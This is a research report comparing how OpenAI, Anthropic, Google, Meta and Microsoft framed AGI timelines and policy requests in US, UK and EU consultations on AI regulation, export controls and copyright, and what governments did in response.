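The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, and Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, so the institute's survival was uncertain when the companies filed in March 2025. Anthropic wanted to preserve it, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it, and Google supported voluntary federal evaluations without naming the institute.

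In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission. In July the White House gave CAISI a role in 17 of the plan's recommended actions, including testing frontier models and helping plan responses to AI system failures. All three companies got most of what they wanted, so this looks like a success for the industry.

The wording most suggests OpenAI's influence. OpenAI had proposed checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence" and comparing American AI with that of adversaries. The plan directs CAISI to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and to assess the state of international competition. But the White House took this passage almost word for word from the Commerce Department's June announcement, so any influence must have come before then. The terms are also standard in national security, and after the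 release of DeepSeek's R1 in January, officials had their own reasons to want Chinese models examined. None of the three filings mentions one of CAISI's new tasks, testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The institute may have survived more because three of the largest AI developers wanted its work to continue than because of a decisive paragraph in any one company's submission. If developers had called it a burden, an administration that wanted to lighten the burden on them could easily have justified closing it. This explanation is inferred from the order of events.

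An official's account would be stronger evidence. Wikipedia names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, as the plan's primary staff drafter. He could know which submissions he consulted for a passage, but not necessarily why his superiors approved it. Dated drafts would also help, especially if they showed that a measure first appeared soon after a filing and in the same unusual words.

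Records of meetings would matter as much, because companies also lobby the government directly. Dinesh, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, puts federal lobbying spending since 2020 at $90.9 million for Meta, $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic. A company could have made a request in person first and repeated it in its filing only for the record.

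## Other US consultations from 2023 to 2026

AI developers had been answering US consultations for almost two years before they commented on the AI Action Plan. In 2023, OpenAI gave no date for advanced AI, and Anthropic did not base any of its recommendations on one. The forecast Anthropic made in March 2025 was therefore a change, and the company repeated the forecast seven weeks later in a filing on chip exports. OpenAI wrote to the White House again in October 2025 and still gave no date.

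### Future models without dates, 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology policy, asked how companies could show that their AI systems deserve trust. It received about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

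OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) does not mention AGI. OpenAI was then open to much stricter regulation than it would be two years later, and it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence to create any model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. This proposal did not depend on a forecast, because the requirement would apply whenever such a model was developed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's leaders had written in a public letter that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

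Anthropic took a similar approach in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023). It wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their government before starting them. It also wanted mandatory red teaming, in which outsiders would try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model before its release. Developers would have to halt deployment if tests showed that a model had crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic discussed the timeline for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but said only that nobody knew when large models could be made fully interpretable.

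In its filing, Anthropic suggested that developers report any training run of at least 10^26 calculations, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure. Officials may have taken it from Anthropic, but they could also have chosen it independently, because it is a round number a little above the largest training runs of the time. NTIA published a report in March 2024 recommending independent audits of high-risk AI systems.

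Biden's order also required NTIA to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download. In its request for comment, NTIA (2024) said it would use the responses in a report to the president. Unlike the later notice on the AI Action Plan, this request came close to asking for forecasts, since one question was how governments and companies could make plans that would still be useful as the technology changed.

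Meta answered that lawmakers should avoid writing rules about the technology itself because it keeps changing. It argued that regulation adopted before common standards had matured would be "redundant at best". Meta gave no dates in this answer. The closest it came to a forecast elsewhere in its discussion of open models was to cite an estimate that training the next generation of language models would cost over $1 billion within a few years. Meta mainly asked the government to minimise restrictions on open models.

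OpenAI (2024) addressed timing more directly, writing that researchers disagreed about how likely catastrophic risks were and how soon they might arise. It concluded that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent." It proposed that developers assess these risks only for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. It also praised the AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach.

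NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), largely gave Meta what it wanted. According to the Benton Institute's summary, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them immediately. Monitoring lets officials avoid guessing when dangerous models will arrive, but it works only if they have time to act after they see the first warning signs and before someone releases a dangerous model. They are less likely to have that time if the timeline to powerful AI is short.

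OpenAI asked for milder regulation in 2025 than in 2023, although its language about AGI had become more urgent. In 2023 it supported licences and did not mention AGI. By March 2025 it wrote that the industry "approaches" AGI, but asked for a voluntary partnership and protection from state laws. If its requests had followed mainly from its expectations about AGI, they should have become stronger. The change of administration and the growing number of state bills probably explain more of the shift than new evidence about the risks does. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did not significantly increase the risk of biological attacks, but that finding concerned an existing model, and OpenAI had proposed licences for future ones.

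### Anthropic's date as a reason for export controls

Anthropic's most direct argument based on a date is in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April. The AI diffusion rule was an interim final rule, so it took effect while the Commerce Department was still accepting comments. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Anthropic asked the department to keep and tighten the rule without changing the deadline.

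The filing describes the arrival of powerful AI in several ways:

| Wording | Period it implies |
|---|---|
| "in the next few years" | No fixed end |
| "may emerge by 2027" | Before 2027 starts, or before it ends |
| "during this administration, emerging as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest, 20 January 2029 at the latest |
| "could be only 18-36 months away" | Late October 2026 to late April 2028 |

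The range of 18 to 36 months starts at the same point as the March forecast and runs four months past the end of 2027. Anthropic also introduced its prediction for the current administration with "we anticipate", which is slightly weaker than "will be built" on the first page of its March filing. Seven weeks is too short to show whether a company revises its forecasts in response to new evidence.

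Anthropic's definition of powerful AI became less clear. The company repeated its four properties, including intellectual ability matching that of Nobel Prize winners, but a footnote also defined the term as systems that are a "major advancement beyond today's AI model capabilities". A model could meet the footnote's definition without coming near the Nobel standard, so Anthropic's prediction could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

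*Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's web announcement of the filing, gave no year and referred only to AI systems developed "in the coming years". The March announcement had been more definite than its filing. Since the two announcements differ from their filings in opposite directions, the differences may come from loose drafting rather than a deliberate choice about what to tell the public.

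Anthropic explicitly connected its request to its timeline for powerful AI, which companies rarely do. It argued that the first country to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", and that this might happen by 2027. It also argued that China's developers depended on American chips because Chinese ones were worse, so export controls would do the most good if the government applied them immediately.

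As evidence that Chinese chips were worse, Anthropic calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about half as many calculations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. It also cited Epoch AI's estimate that American developers were increasing the computing power used for training fivefold each year, compared with threefold for Chinese developers. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training computing power would grow by a factor of 5/3 a year, reaching about 2.2 times its starting value after 18 months and 4.6 times after 36.

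This calculation complicates the argument for urgency, because Anthropic wrote that the rule's benefits would "compound with time". The controls would therefore have less effect if powerful AI came in 18 months than if it came in 36. But China could use a long wait to improve its own chips. The controls are most valuable if powerful AI arrives after the gap has widened but before Chinese chips can close it. Anthropic's range of dates may well fall in that period, but Anthropic did not estimate in the filing when the period ends.

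Anthropic offered little support for the "decisive strategic advantage", the weakest step in its argument. If China built a similar system six months after the United States, the advantage would be decisive only if the United States could use those six months to do something China could not later undo, and a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive does not show whether it could.

Anthropic's electricity timeline also shifted. In March it set a target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. In April it cited a McKinsey projection that American AI infrastructure would lead to 50 additional gigawatts by 2030. Its date for powerful AI stayed the same, and it did not explain why the same amount of power could come three years later.

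Some of the evidence on smuggling in Anthropic's filing was poor. One case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. By the filing's figures, Nvidia's H100 cost around $23,500, so these were not advanced AI chips. Another involved a woman who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump, but the article Anthropic cited is about Intel processors for ordinary computers. A more relevant case was in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips.

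Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Fortune reported. Both companies had money at stake.

### How the government repealed the diffusion rule

On 13 May 2025, two weeks after Anthropic filed its comment, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and planned to rescind it, the opposite of what Anthropic had asked. Although the diffusion rule was a regulation rather than a request for information, export control law exempts such rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, so Anthropic lacked the legal leverage that a company normally has when it comments on a rule.

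A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also found that the department's blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

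The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule, even though nobody was enforcing it, because the government has five years to pursue violations. The Commerce Department had meanwhile considered going further. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026.

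The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores earlier licence requirements for many countries and adds new ones for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because buyers there might divert chips. It also requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

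Parts of the new rule resemble Anthropic's earlier requests for closer review of chip orders from countries with a smuggling risk, and for agreements that would deal with Chinese companies' remote access to chips. But the rule exempts sales to companies with American headquarters in the five countries, subject to reporting. This exemption helps large American cloud providers. Google had complained on their behalf about the diffusion rule in March 2025.

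Just over 18 months passed between the announcement that Commerce would not enforce the old rule and the day the new one took effect. Anthropic had warned that powerful AI might be only 18 months away. If that forecast was right, the government could have missed the whole period in which the controls mattered most.

In a press release on the new rule, the Commerce Department's export control bureau calls the chips "super intelligence (SI) chips" (BIS, 2026). The term could mislead anyone searching government documents for AGI forecasts, because it refers to existing hardware and the bureau does not predict when AI will exceed human ability.

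### A research plan for the next three to five years

On 29 April 2025, the government used a Federal Register notice to request ideas for a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. It asked what federal agencies should prioritise over the next three to five years, especially in areas that companies were unlikely to fund. It suggested responses of two pages and allowed up to ten. Respondents had submitted about 350 comments by the 29 May deadline. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* includes the 333 left after the removal of duplicates and irrelevant messages.

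AGI timelines are unusually relevant to a research plan. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, before the end of the period officials were planning for, it could then do much of the research itself. That prospect might change how officials weigh a five-year grant to train scientists against a one-year project to make AI systems safer. The government also said it would consider the responses to its AI Action Plan notice, so Anthropic's March forecast was already among the material for the new plan.

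Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* summarises the replies from Anthropic, Google, Amazon and IBM. None of the passages it quotes gives a date for AGI, though the full replies may. Google wanted to teach scientists to use AI, and Amazon wanted continued federal support for research with universities. Both wanted the government to take a leading role in technical standards.

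IBM wrote about American dominance "well into the coming decades". It recommended research on alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, because transformers use a lot of energy and sometimes generate false information. This advice makes the most sense if AGI is far enough away for a new design to replace the transformer first, although better designs could still make AI cheaper and easier to understand even if transformers lead to AGI soon.

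Anthropic mainly asked for interpretability research. It had not asked for this in its March filing, yet the AI Action Plan published in July included a federal research programme on how models reach their outputs. Anthropic may therefore have influenced that part of the plan through a different docket, though the evidence is weak because other researchers had also long wanted such funding. Still, comparing the plan only with the responses to its own notice can miss requests that officials had received elsewhere.

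### OpenAI's letter on electricity and regulation

In the autumn of 2025 the White House science office asked which federal regulations were holding back AI. OpenAI's letter of 27 October appears to be a reply. It does not cite the docket number, but it is addressed to the head of the office, proposes many regulatory changes and includes the usual permission for the government to reuse its contents without attribution.

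Lehane (2025), by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, mentioned AGI only when stating the company's mission, to ensure that it "benefits all of humanity". The word "approaches" had gone. The letter is much more exact about other matters:

| Subject | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New power capacity for the United States | 100 gigawatts a year | From 2026 |
| OpenAI's Stargate data centre commitments | 10 gigawatts and $500 billion | End of 2025 |
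| Workers needed for OpenAI's construction plans | 20% of the current workforce in some skilled trades | Over five years |
| Americans gaining AI skills through OpenAI's certification programme | 10 million | By 2030 |
| China's goal of leading the world in AI | None | By 2030 |
| AGI | None | None |

OpenAI called the difference between American and Chinese power construction an "electron gap". China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and the United States added 51. In a passage about growth in global electricity, the letter gives the American share as 12%, but 51 is 12% of China's 429. If China accounted for more than half of the world's growth, as OpenAI wrote, the American share of that growth could have been as low as 6%.

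OpenAI's proposed 100 gigawatts a year would roughly double the rate at which the US builds generating capacity. The figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027, which covers only AI, because it also includes ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old power plants. OpenAI's proposal has no end date, so it reads as a permanent national policy rather than preparation for a particular system.

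OpenAI could justify the extra power without AGI because it needed electricity to serve its weekly users, whose number had doubled since March from 400 million to 800 million. In the letter, OpenAI also promises large economic benefits from construction alone, citing an internal estimate that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years.

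The timing of the physical obstacles is easier to estimate than the timing of AGI. OpenAI wrote that some critical equipment took over two years to arrive and that one transmission line in the Midwest had taken 13 years to complete. New lines could still affect who could afford to run powerful AI widely, even if they came too late to affect who built it first.

The government had already begun to act on some of the requests. A week before the letter, the Energy Department recommended standard national rules for connecting large users to the grid. OpenAI also praised a faster federal process for approving cloud software, which it had requested in March. The AI Action Plan did not include that request, so counting only the requests in the plan understates how many the government eventually acted on.

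OpenAI's position on regulation had barely changed. It still wanted companies that worked voluntarily with CAISI to be exempt from state laws on frontier model safety, but its proposal allowed states to try out policies on subjects such as child safety and education.

OpenAI also asked for sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give to CAISI to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Companies might share more data if they knew competitors could not obtain it. But the exemption could also keep the public from obtaining test results for unreleased models.

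The June 2026 executive order on early government access to new models could likewise give officials evidence that the public cannot see. The government probably had no legal duty to invite comments on the order or the voluntary framework, because a president need not consult the public on an executive order and a voluntary framework imposes no binding rules. Developers can still tell officials what they expect their next models to do, but without a docket, outsiders cannot compare those forecasts or check them later.

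## UK consultations

UK departments often publish only a summary of consultation responses, so readers may depend on companies to release the full text. OpenAI and Google released their full responses to a consultation on copyright and AI that closed in February 2025. Neither response gave a date for AGI, and OpenAI wrote that it "can't predict" how quickly its newest models would scale. Sixteen days later, OpenAI told the US government that the American AI industry "approaches" AGI.

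### The 2023 white paper on AI regulation

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Regulators would at first have no legal duty to follow them.

The UK Government published its reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in February 2024. The reply summarises 359 written responses by theme and names only respondents who used the online survey and agreed to be listed. Microsoft is listed, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are not. They may still have responded, because 150 of the responses came by email and the government did not name those senders.

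In her foreword, the minister wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "all supported the UK's approach". She did not quote them or say whether they had expressed this support in the consultation. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that it supported licences, and Anthropic asked it for compulsory registration. Both proposals went well beyond the white paper. The companies may have liked the five principles but wanted stricter rules for the most powerful models. At the government's meetings with industry, participants disagreed about whether licences would encourage responsible development or just entrench a few large companies.

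The glossary of the government's reply does contain an AGI timeline, though not one from a named submission. Citing OpenAI, it defines AGI as a theoretical form of AI that would match or exceed humans across "most economically valuable work". It adds that a number of AI companies believe AGI "may be achievable within the next twenty years", while other experts think it could take many decades or never happen. The government did not name the companies or cite a source for the figure. The wording stops short of a prediction that AGI will arrive by February 2044, twenty years after the reply. In their public letter of 2023, OpenAI's leaders had written of ten years.

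The government kept its plan to work through existing regulators and gave them £10 million to build expertise. Over half of those who answered the question thought a legal duty to consider the principles would strengthen the regulators' mandates, but the government decided against one for the time being.

It also made a case for future binding rules on the few developers of the most capable general models. It suggested choosing which models to cover by forecasting their capabilities from the computing power used in training and from benchmark results. Such rules, like the licences OpenAI had supported, would not require predicting when AGI will arrive. Respondents had objected that computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, and the government agreed to use such measures carefully.

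The date matters more for deciding when to pass the law. The government wanted to wait until it understood the risks, and argued that voluntary measures let it keep pace with "rapid and uncertain advances". Waiting, like following NTIA's advice to monitor open models, could leave officials too little time to act if progress was fast. Just under a third of those who answered one question about the policy's economic impact wanted the government to regulate quickly because AI was advancing quickly.

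The government took its main step on frontier models outside the consultation, which had already closed when it created the AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Leading companies pledged to give the institute priority access to their systems, but testing was voluntary and the institute had no regulatory powers. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election without having passed binding rules. The Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

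### Text and data mining and the opt-out

Text and data mining is the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of text, images or other material. Training an AI model involves this kind of analysis. The software usually has to copy the material first, and copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The UK has had an exception for text and data mining since 2014, but the law firm DLA Piper explains that it covers only non-commercial mining of works the user can lawfully access. A company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model therefore needs a licence.

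From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the Labour government consulted on four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright by requiring licences in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad exception that allows mining for any purpose, with no opt-out.
- Option 3: allow mining unless the rights holder opts out, and make developers disclose more about their training data.

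The government preferred Option 3, under which a developer could copy any work it had lawful access to unless the owner had objected. Owners would object through a signal that software can read. The most common one is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit.

Google wrote that robots.txt can block individual pages and files, while OpenAI wrote that it is not precise enough to treat files on the same website differently. Google is right about what the file can do, but a photographer cannot use it to protect a copy of a picture on someone else's website, because only that site's owner controls its robots.txt. Each company's view suited its request. Google would accept an opt-out and already offered one for its own models, while OpenAI wanted an exception without one.

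### What OpenAI and Google wrote

Google and OpenAI published their responses at the request of the House of Commons science committee, according to *UK AI and copyright consultation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The committee's chair had earlier asked both companies about their responses after they declined to send representatives to a hearing, Mann (2025) reported in *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright*.

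OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) includes the company's full response, filed on the last day of the consultation. The response mentions AGI only in describing OpenAI's mission, where it defines the term as "AI that's at least as smart as a person". This definition is loose because people differ in intelligence and it names no tasks, but OpenAI's US filing doesn't define the term.

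OpenAI left 17 questions unanswered but answered the last one, about other developments that might affect copyright. It described its new reasoning models, which spend longer on a problem before answering. Although it could not predict how quickly they would scale, it expected "more capable AI, in more places, sooner", without specifying a baseline for "sooner". It was more confident in its US filing, where it wrote that it saw "no reason" for rapid advances on benchmarks to stop in the near future.

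OpenAI asked for Option 2, on the condition that developers obtain their copies lawfully, use them only for training, and take reasonable steps to stop models from reproducing protected works. It argued that an easy opt-out could make most copyrighted data unavailable, leaving only the richest companies with enough. It counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer, although it cited its $500 billion Stargate data centre project in the same response.

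Google (2025) did not mention AGI in its 14-page response. It called Option 2 the most competitive choice but asked for a version of Option 3 with lighter disclosure rules and a new exception for commercial research. It did not define commercial research. If the term covered developing AI models and rights holders could not opt out, the research exception would largely undo the opt-out in Option 3. Google also wrote that training on the open web "must be free", so rights holders could refuse to let Google use their work but would have no automatic right to payment.

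Google came closest to a timeline claim when it said that major AI breakthroughs were occurring "on 6-12 month cycles". It used this figure to argue against Option 1, which might lead developers to withhold new models from the UK. At that pace, a one-year delay would put British users one or two breakthroughs behind. The same delay would usually matter little if breakthroughs came every five years, so the argument depends on the speed of progress, though not on AGI. Google did not cite a source for the figure or define a major breakthrough.

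In a letter to the parliamentary committee, which was not a consultation response, Google (2025) left out the claim about breakthroughs. It also softened its position on disclosure. In the consultation it had warned about "excessive transparency requirements", but told the committee that "getting the detail right will be critical".

Anthropic also responded to the consultation. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice that any new rules on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or likeness) should avoid "overbreadth that impedes new creativity and expression".

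### What happened to the requests

The government received 11,520 responses, most of them reflecting the views of rights holders and the creative industries. Many used or adapted template letters. Most respondents rejected Option 3, and in March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred that option. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that the government also ruled out Option 2. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, some form of exception remains possible.

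| Request | Who asked | Government position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exception with no opt-out | OpenAI | Ruled out |
| Exception with an opt-out | Google | No longer preferred, but still possible |
| No detailed disclosure of training data | OpenAI, Google | Best practice developed with industry, with legislation possible later |
| No compulsory licensing schemes | OpenAI, Google | No intervention in the licensing market for now |
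| No separate UK standard for labelling AI content | OpenAI | Best practice, and work towards common international solutions |
| No use of copyright law against digital replicas | OpenAI, Google | Further work, including on a possible personality right |

OpenAI and Google did not get the exceptions they wanted, but they avoided new legal duties for now. The outcome may matter less to them than to smaller British developers. Large AI companies told the government that they train their foundation models outside the UK, usually in the United States. The UK Government acknowledged that small companies may find it harder to take advantage of other countries' laws.

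Copyright also dominated the US consultation on the AI Action Plan, yet the plan does not mention it. The British government, by contrast, dropped its preferred policy and listed the "strong views from the consultation" among its reasons. It was also under pressure from the House of Lords, which had tried to amend a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The resulting Act required the government to publish the 2026 report.

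The report came out 55 weeks after the consultation closed, well past the 12 weeks in the government's guidance. On Google's figures, that was long enough for one or two major breakthroughs. Google had treated the speed of AI progress as a reason to avoid delay, while the government gave the "rapidly evolving AI sector" as a reason to gather more evidence before changing the law. Speed alone doesn't justify either conclusion. Waiting is sensible if better evidence will arrive before the decision matters, and a forecast of AI capabilities would help officials judge whether it will.

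### Why there is no date

The wording of the questions is a weak explanation for the missing AGI dates. The copyright survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, but neither did the notice for the US AI Action Plan, and Anthropic still gave a date in its response to that notice. The copyright survey's last question was also open enough for OpenAI to discuss future models.

The UK consultation's subject, copyright, explains more, especially for Google. Google's US filing mentions AGI only once, to introduce requests about leadership and national security rather than copyright. An AGI date would also have done little to help either company's case in the UK, because British copyright law has little effect on who builds AGI first if the largest models are trained elsewhere.

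Both companies assured the government that AI would create opportunities for artists rather than replace them. A forecast that AI would soon match people at most intellectual work would have made that harder to believe.

OpenAI's responses also varied with the audience: it wrote to the US and UK governments about copyright within 16 days, but its American response was far more urgent. It warned American officials that losing fair use would leave the race with China "effectively over". It told British officials that restrictive rules would drive investment and researchers abroad, and that the UK could become the "AI capital of Europe".

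OpenAI and Google gave no date in the UK or in their US filings, so neither the consultation's subject nor its British audience is needed to explain the omission. Anthropic is a better test because it gave the US government a date nine days after the UK deadline. If its full UK response has no date, the company left out an estimate that its chief executive had already published, and either the subject or the audience could be the reason. Anthropic's response to a UK consultation on a broader subject could help show which. One candidate is the call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for testing AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

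## EU consultations

The EU's main consultations on AI concerned how companies should comply with the AI Act, which it had passed in 2024. Four short industry papers from early 2025, available through a German lobby register, argue for lighter rules without mentioning AGI. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the US government a date for powerful AI, but it gave none when it endorsed the EU's Code of Practice that July.

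The Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Under Article 53, providers must document each model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure that Anthropic suggested to the US government in 2023. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later, according to Claims Journal's *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules* (2025).

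### A consultation with few public replies

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the duties vague. Because formal standards would have taken too long, lawmakers provided for a Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation in 2024 and 354 on the first draft. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

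Few of the replies are public. COMMUNIA's completed copy of the 2024 form, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, shows that the Commission planned to report results only in aggregate. Respondents to the survey on the first draft, including The App Association (2024), were promised confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published their replies, and it is unclear whether Meta or Mistral did.

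Germany's lobby register partly fills the gap, because companies that lobby the German government must upload their main position papers. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists a two-page Google summary and a seven-page joint paper from several model providers, both about the second draft. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026) lists Microsoft papers on the second and third drafts. These copies went to German ministries and may differ from what the drafters in Brussels received.

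The joint paper does not name the companies behind it. Microsoft was probably one of them, because a sentence about "overly detailed technical documentation expectations" also appears word for word in Microsoft's own paper from two weeks earlier. Google's two-page summary is weak evidence that the company never raised AGI with the drafters, because Google also registered a 102-page paper, sent on 15 January 2025, that was probably its full response to the second draft.

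### Testing, copyright and disclosure

External testing drew the strongest objections. The second draft would have given outside evaluators "grey-box and white-box access", letting them examine some or all of a model's internal workings. The companies called this "a red line" in their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They wanted evaluators to use models only through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests, and not to publish their results freely.

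The companies argued that deeper access would conflict with their duty to keep models secure. This concern is reasonable if a company has to hand over its model weights, but evaluators could instead work on the company's own computers. If evaluators test only through an API, they may not learn what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

The companies also wanted external assessment to be optional. They suggested encouraging it only if a company lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself and also could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. A company with a strong internal team would therefore never have met both conditions.

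They also suggested that only "substantial" additional risk should count. If the threshold were a 20% increase and each new model were 15% riskier than the last, no release would cross it, but after ten releases the risk would be about four times its original level (1.15^10 ≈ 4).

Microsoft gave better reasons for caution in its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It noted that the Act allows either internal or external testing, that qualified assessors are few, and that the science of evaluation is young. Making outside tests compulsory could therefore use up safety staff without producing reliable results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that outside assessors may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings because they need developers' cooperation to get access to future models.

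On copyright, the second draft would have gone beyond the EU's existing opt-out rule by making developers check the legal status of datasets they obtained from others. The companies said this reversed the burden of proof, because developers would have to show that they had not infringed copyright even if no one had accused them.

The developers wanted to report model size in broad bands rather than exact parameter counts, and to keep training details out of public documents. Google, which was also asking the US government to oppose burdensome AI rules abroad, complained in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that six-monthly reports would keep "essential personnel away from core business".

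The final Code gave the companies some of what they wanted:

| Request | Who asked | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make external testing optional | Joint paper, Microsoft | Required, with exceptions |
| Remove large-scale discrimination from the listed systemic risks | Joint paper | No longer on the mandatory list |
| Remove harmful manipulation from that list | Microsoft | Still on the list |
| Drop copyright checks on datasets from others | Joint paper, Microsoft | Dropped |
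| Drop the contact point for copyright complaints | Joint paper | Kept |
| Limit public disclosure about models | Joint paper, Google | Most documentation goes to regulators and business customers |

A company is exempt from external testing if it cannot find qualified assessors or if its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one. Microsoft had asked for something close to both provisions, but as conditions for encouraging external testing rather than exceptions to a duty.

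Critics thought the large developers had too much influence. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* makes a similar charge, based partly on interviews with insiders. The companies got weaker copyright and disclosure rules but lost on external testing, the strictest form of which they had called a red line.

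### A forecast for the AI Office

The third draft of the Code would have required companies to send forecasts of a new systemic-risk model's capabilities, and a plan for managing its risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model. No US or UK consultation had required such forecasts. Microsoft wanted the requirement removed, saying that most companies would not have finished training by then, so the information would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading".

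The drafters kept a forecasting duty but attached it to each company's overall safety framework. A signatory with systemic-risk models must define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. The company sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office and has to publish a summary only in some circumstances.

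Reaching a risk tier is different from reaching AGI, since a tier might describe, for example, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. But officials would learn far more from an estimate with probabilities and stated assumptions than from OpenAI's statement to the US government that the industry "approaches" AGI. The EU's non-public files may therefore contain better timeline claims than either of the other governments has.

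### The guidelines on general-purpose models

In April 2025 the Commission opened a separate consultation on guidelines about which models the Act covers and who counts as their provider. It first suggested treating a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^22 calculations, and raised the threshold to 10^23 in the guidelines it published in July. The six companies' replies do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any asked for the higher figure.

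The guidelines left the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Google had cited in its US filing, a developer that started at the lower threshold would reach the higher one in about 3.3 years (log 100 ÷ log 4). More models will therefore fall under the strict rules as training compute grows, even if none comes near AGI. The joint paper cited this growing number of models as a reason for lighter reporting.

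### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies had initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

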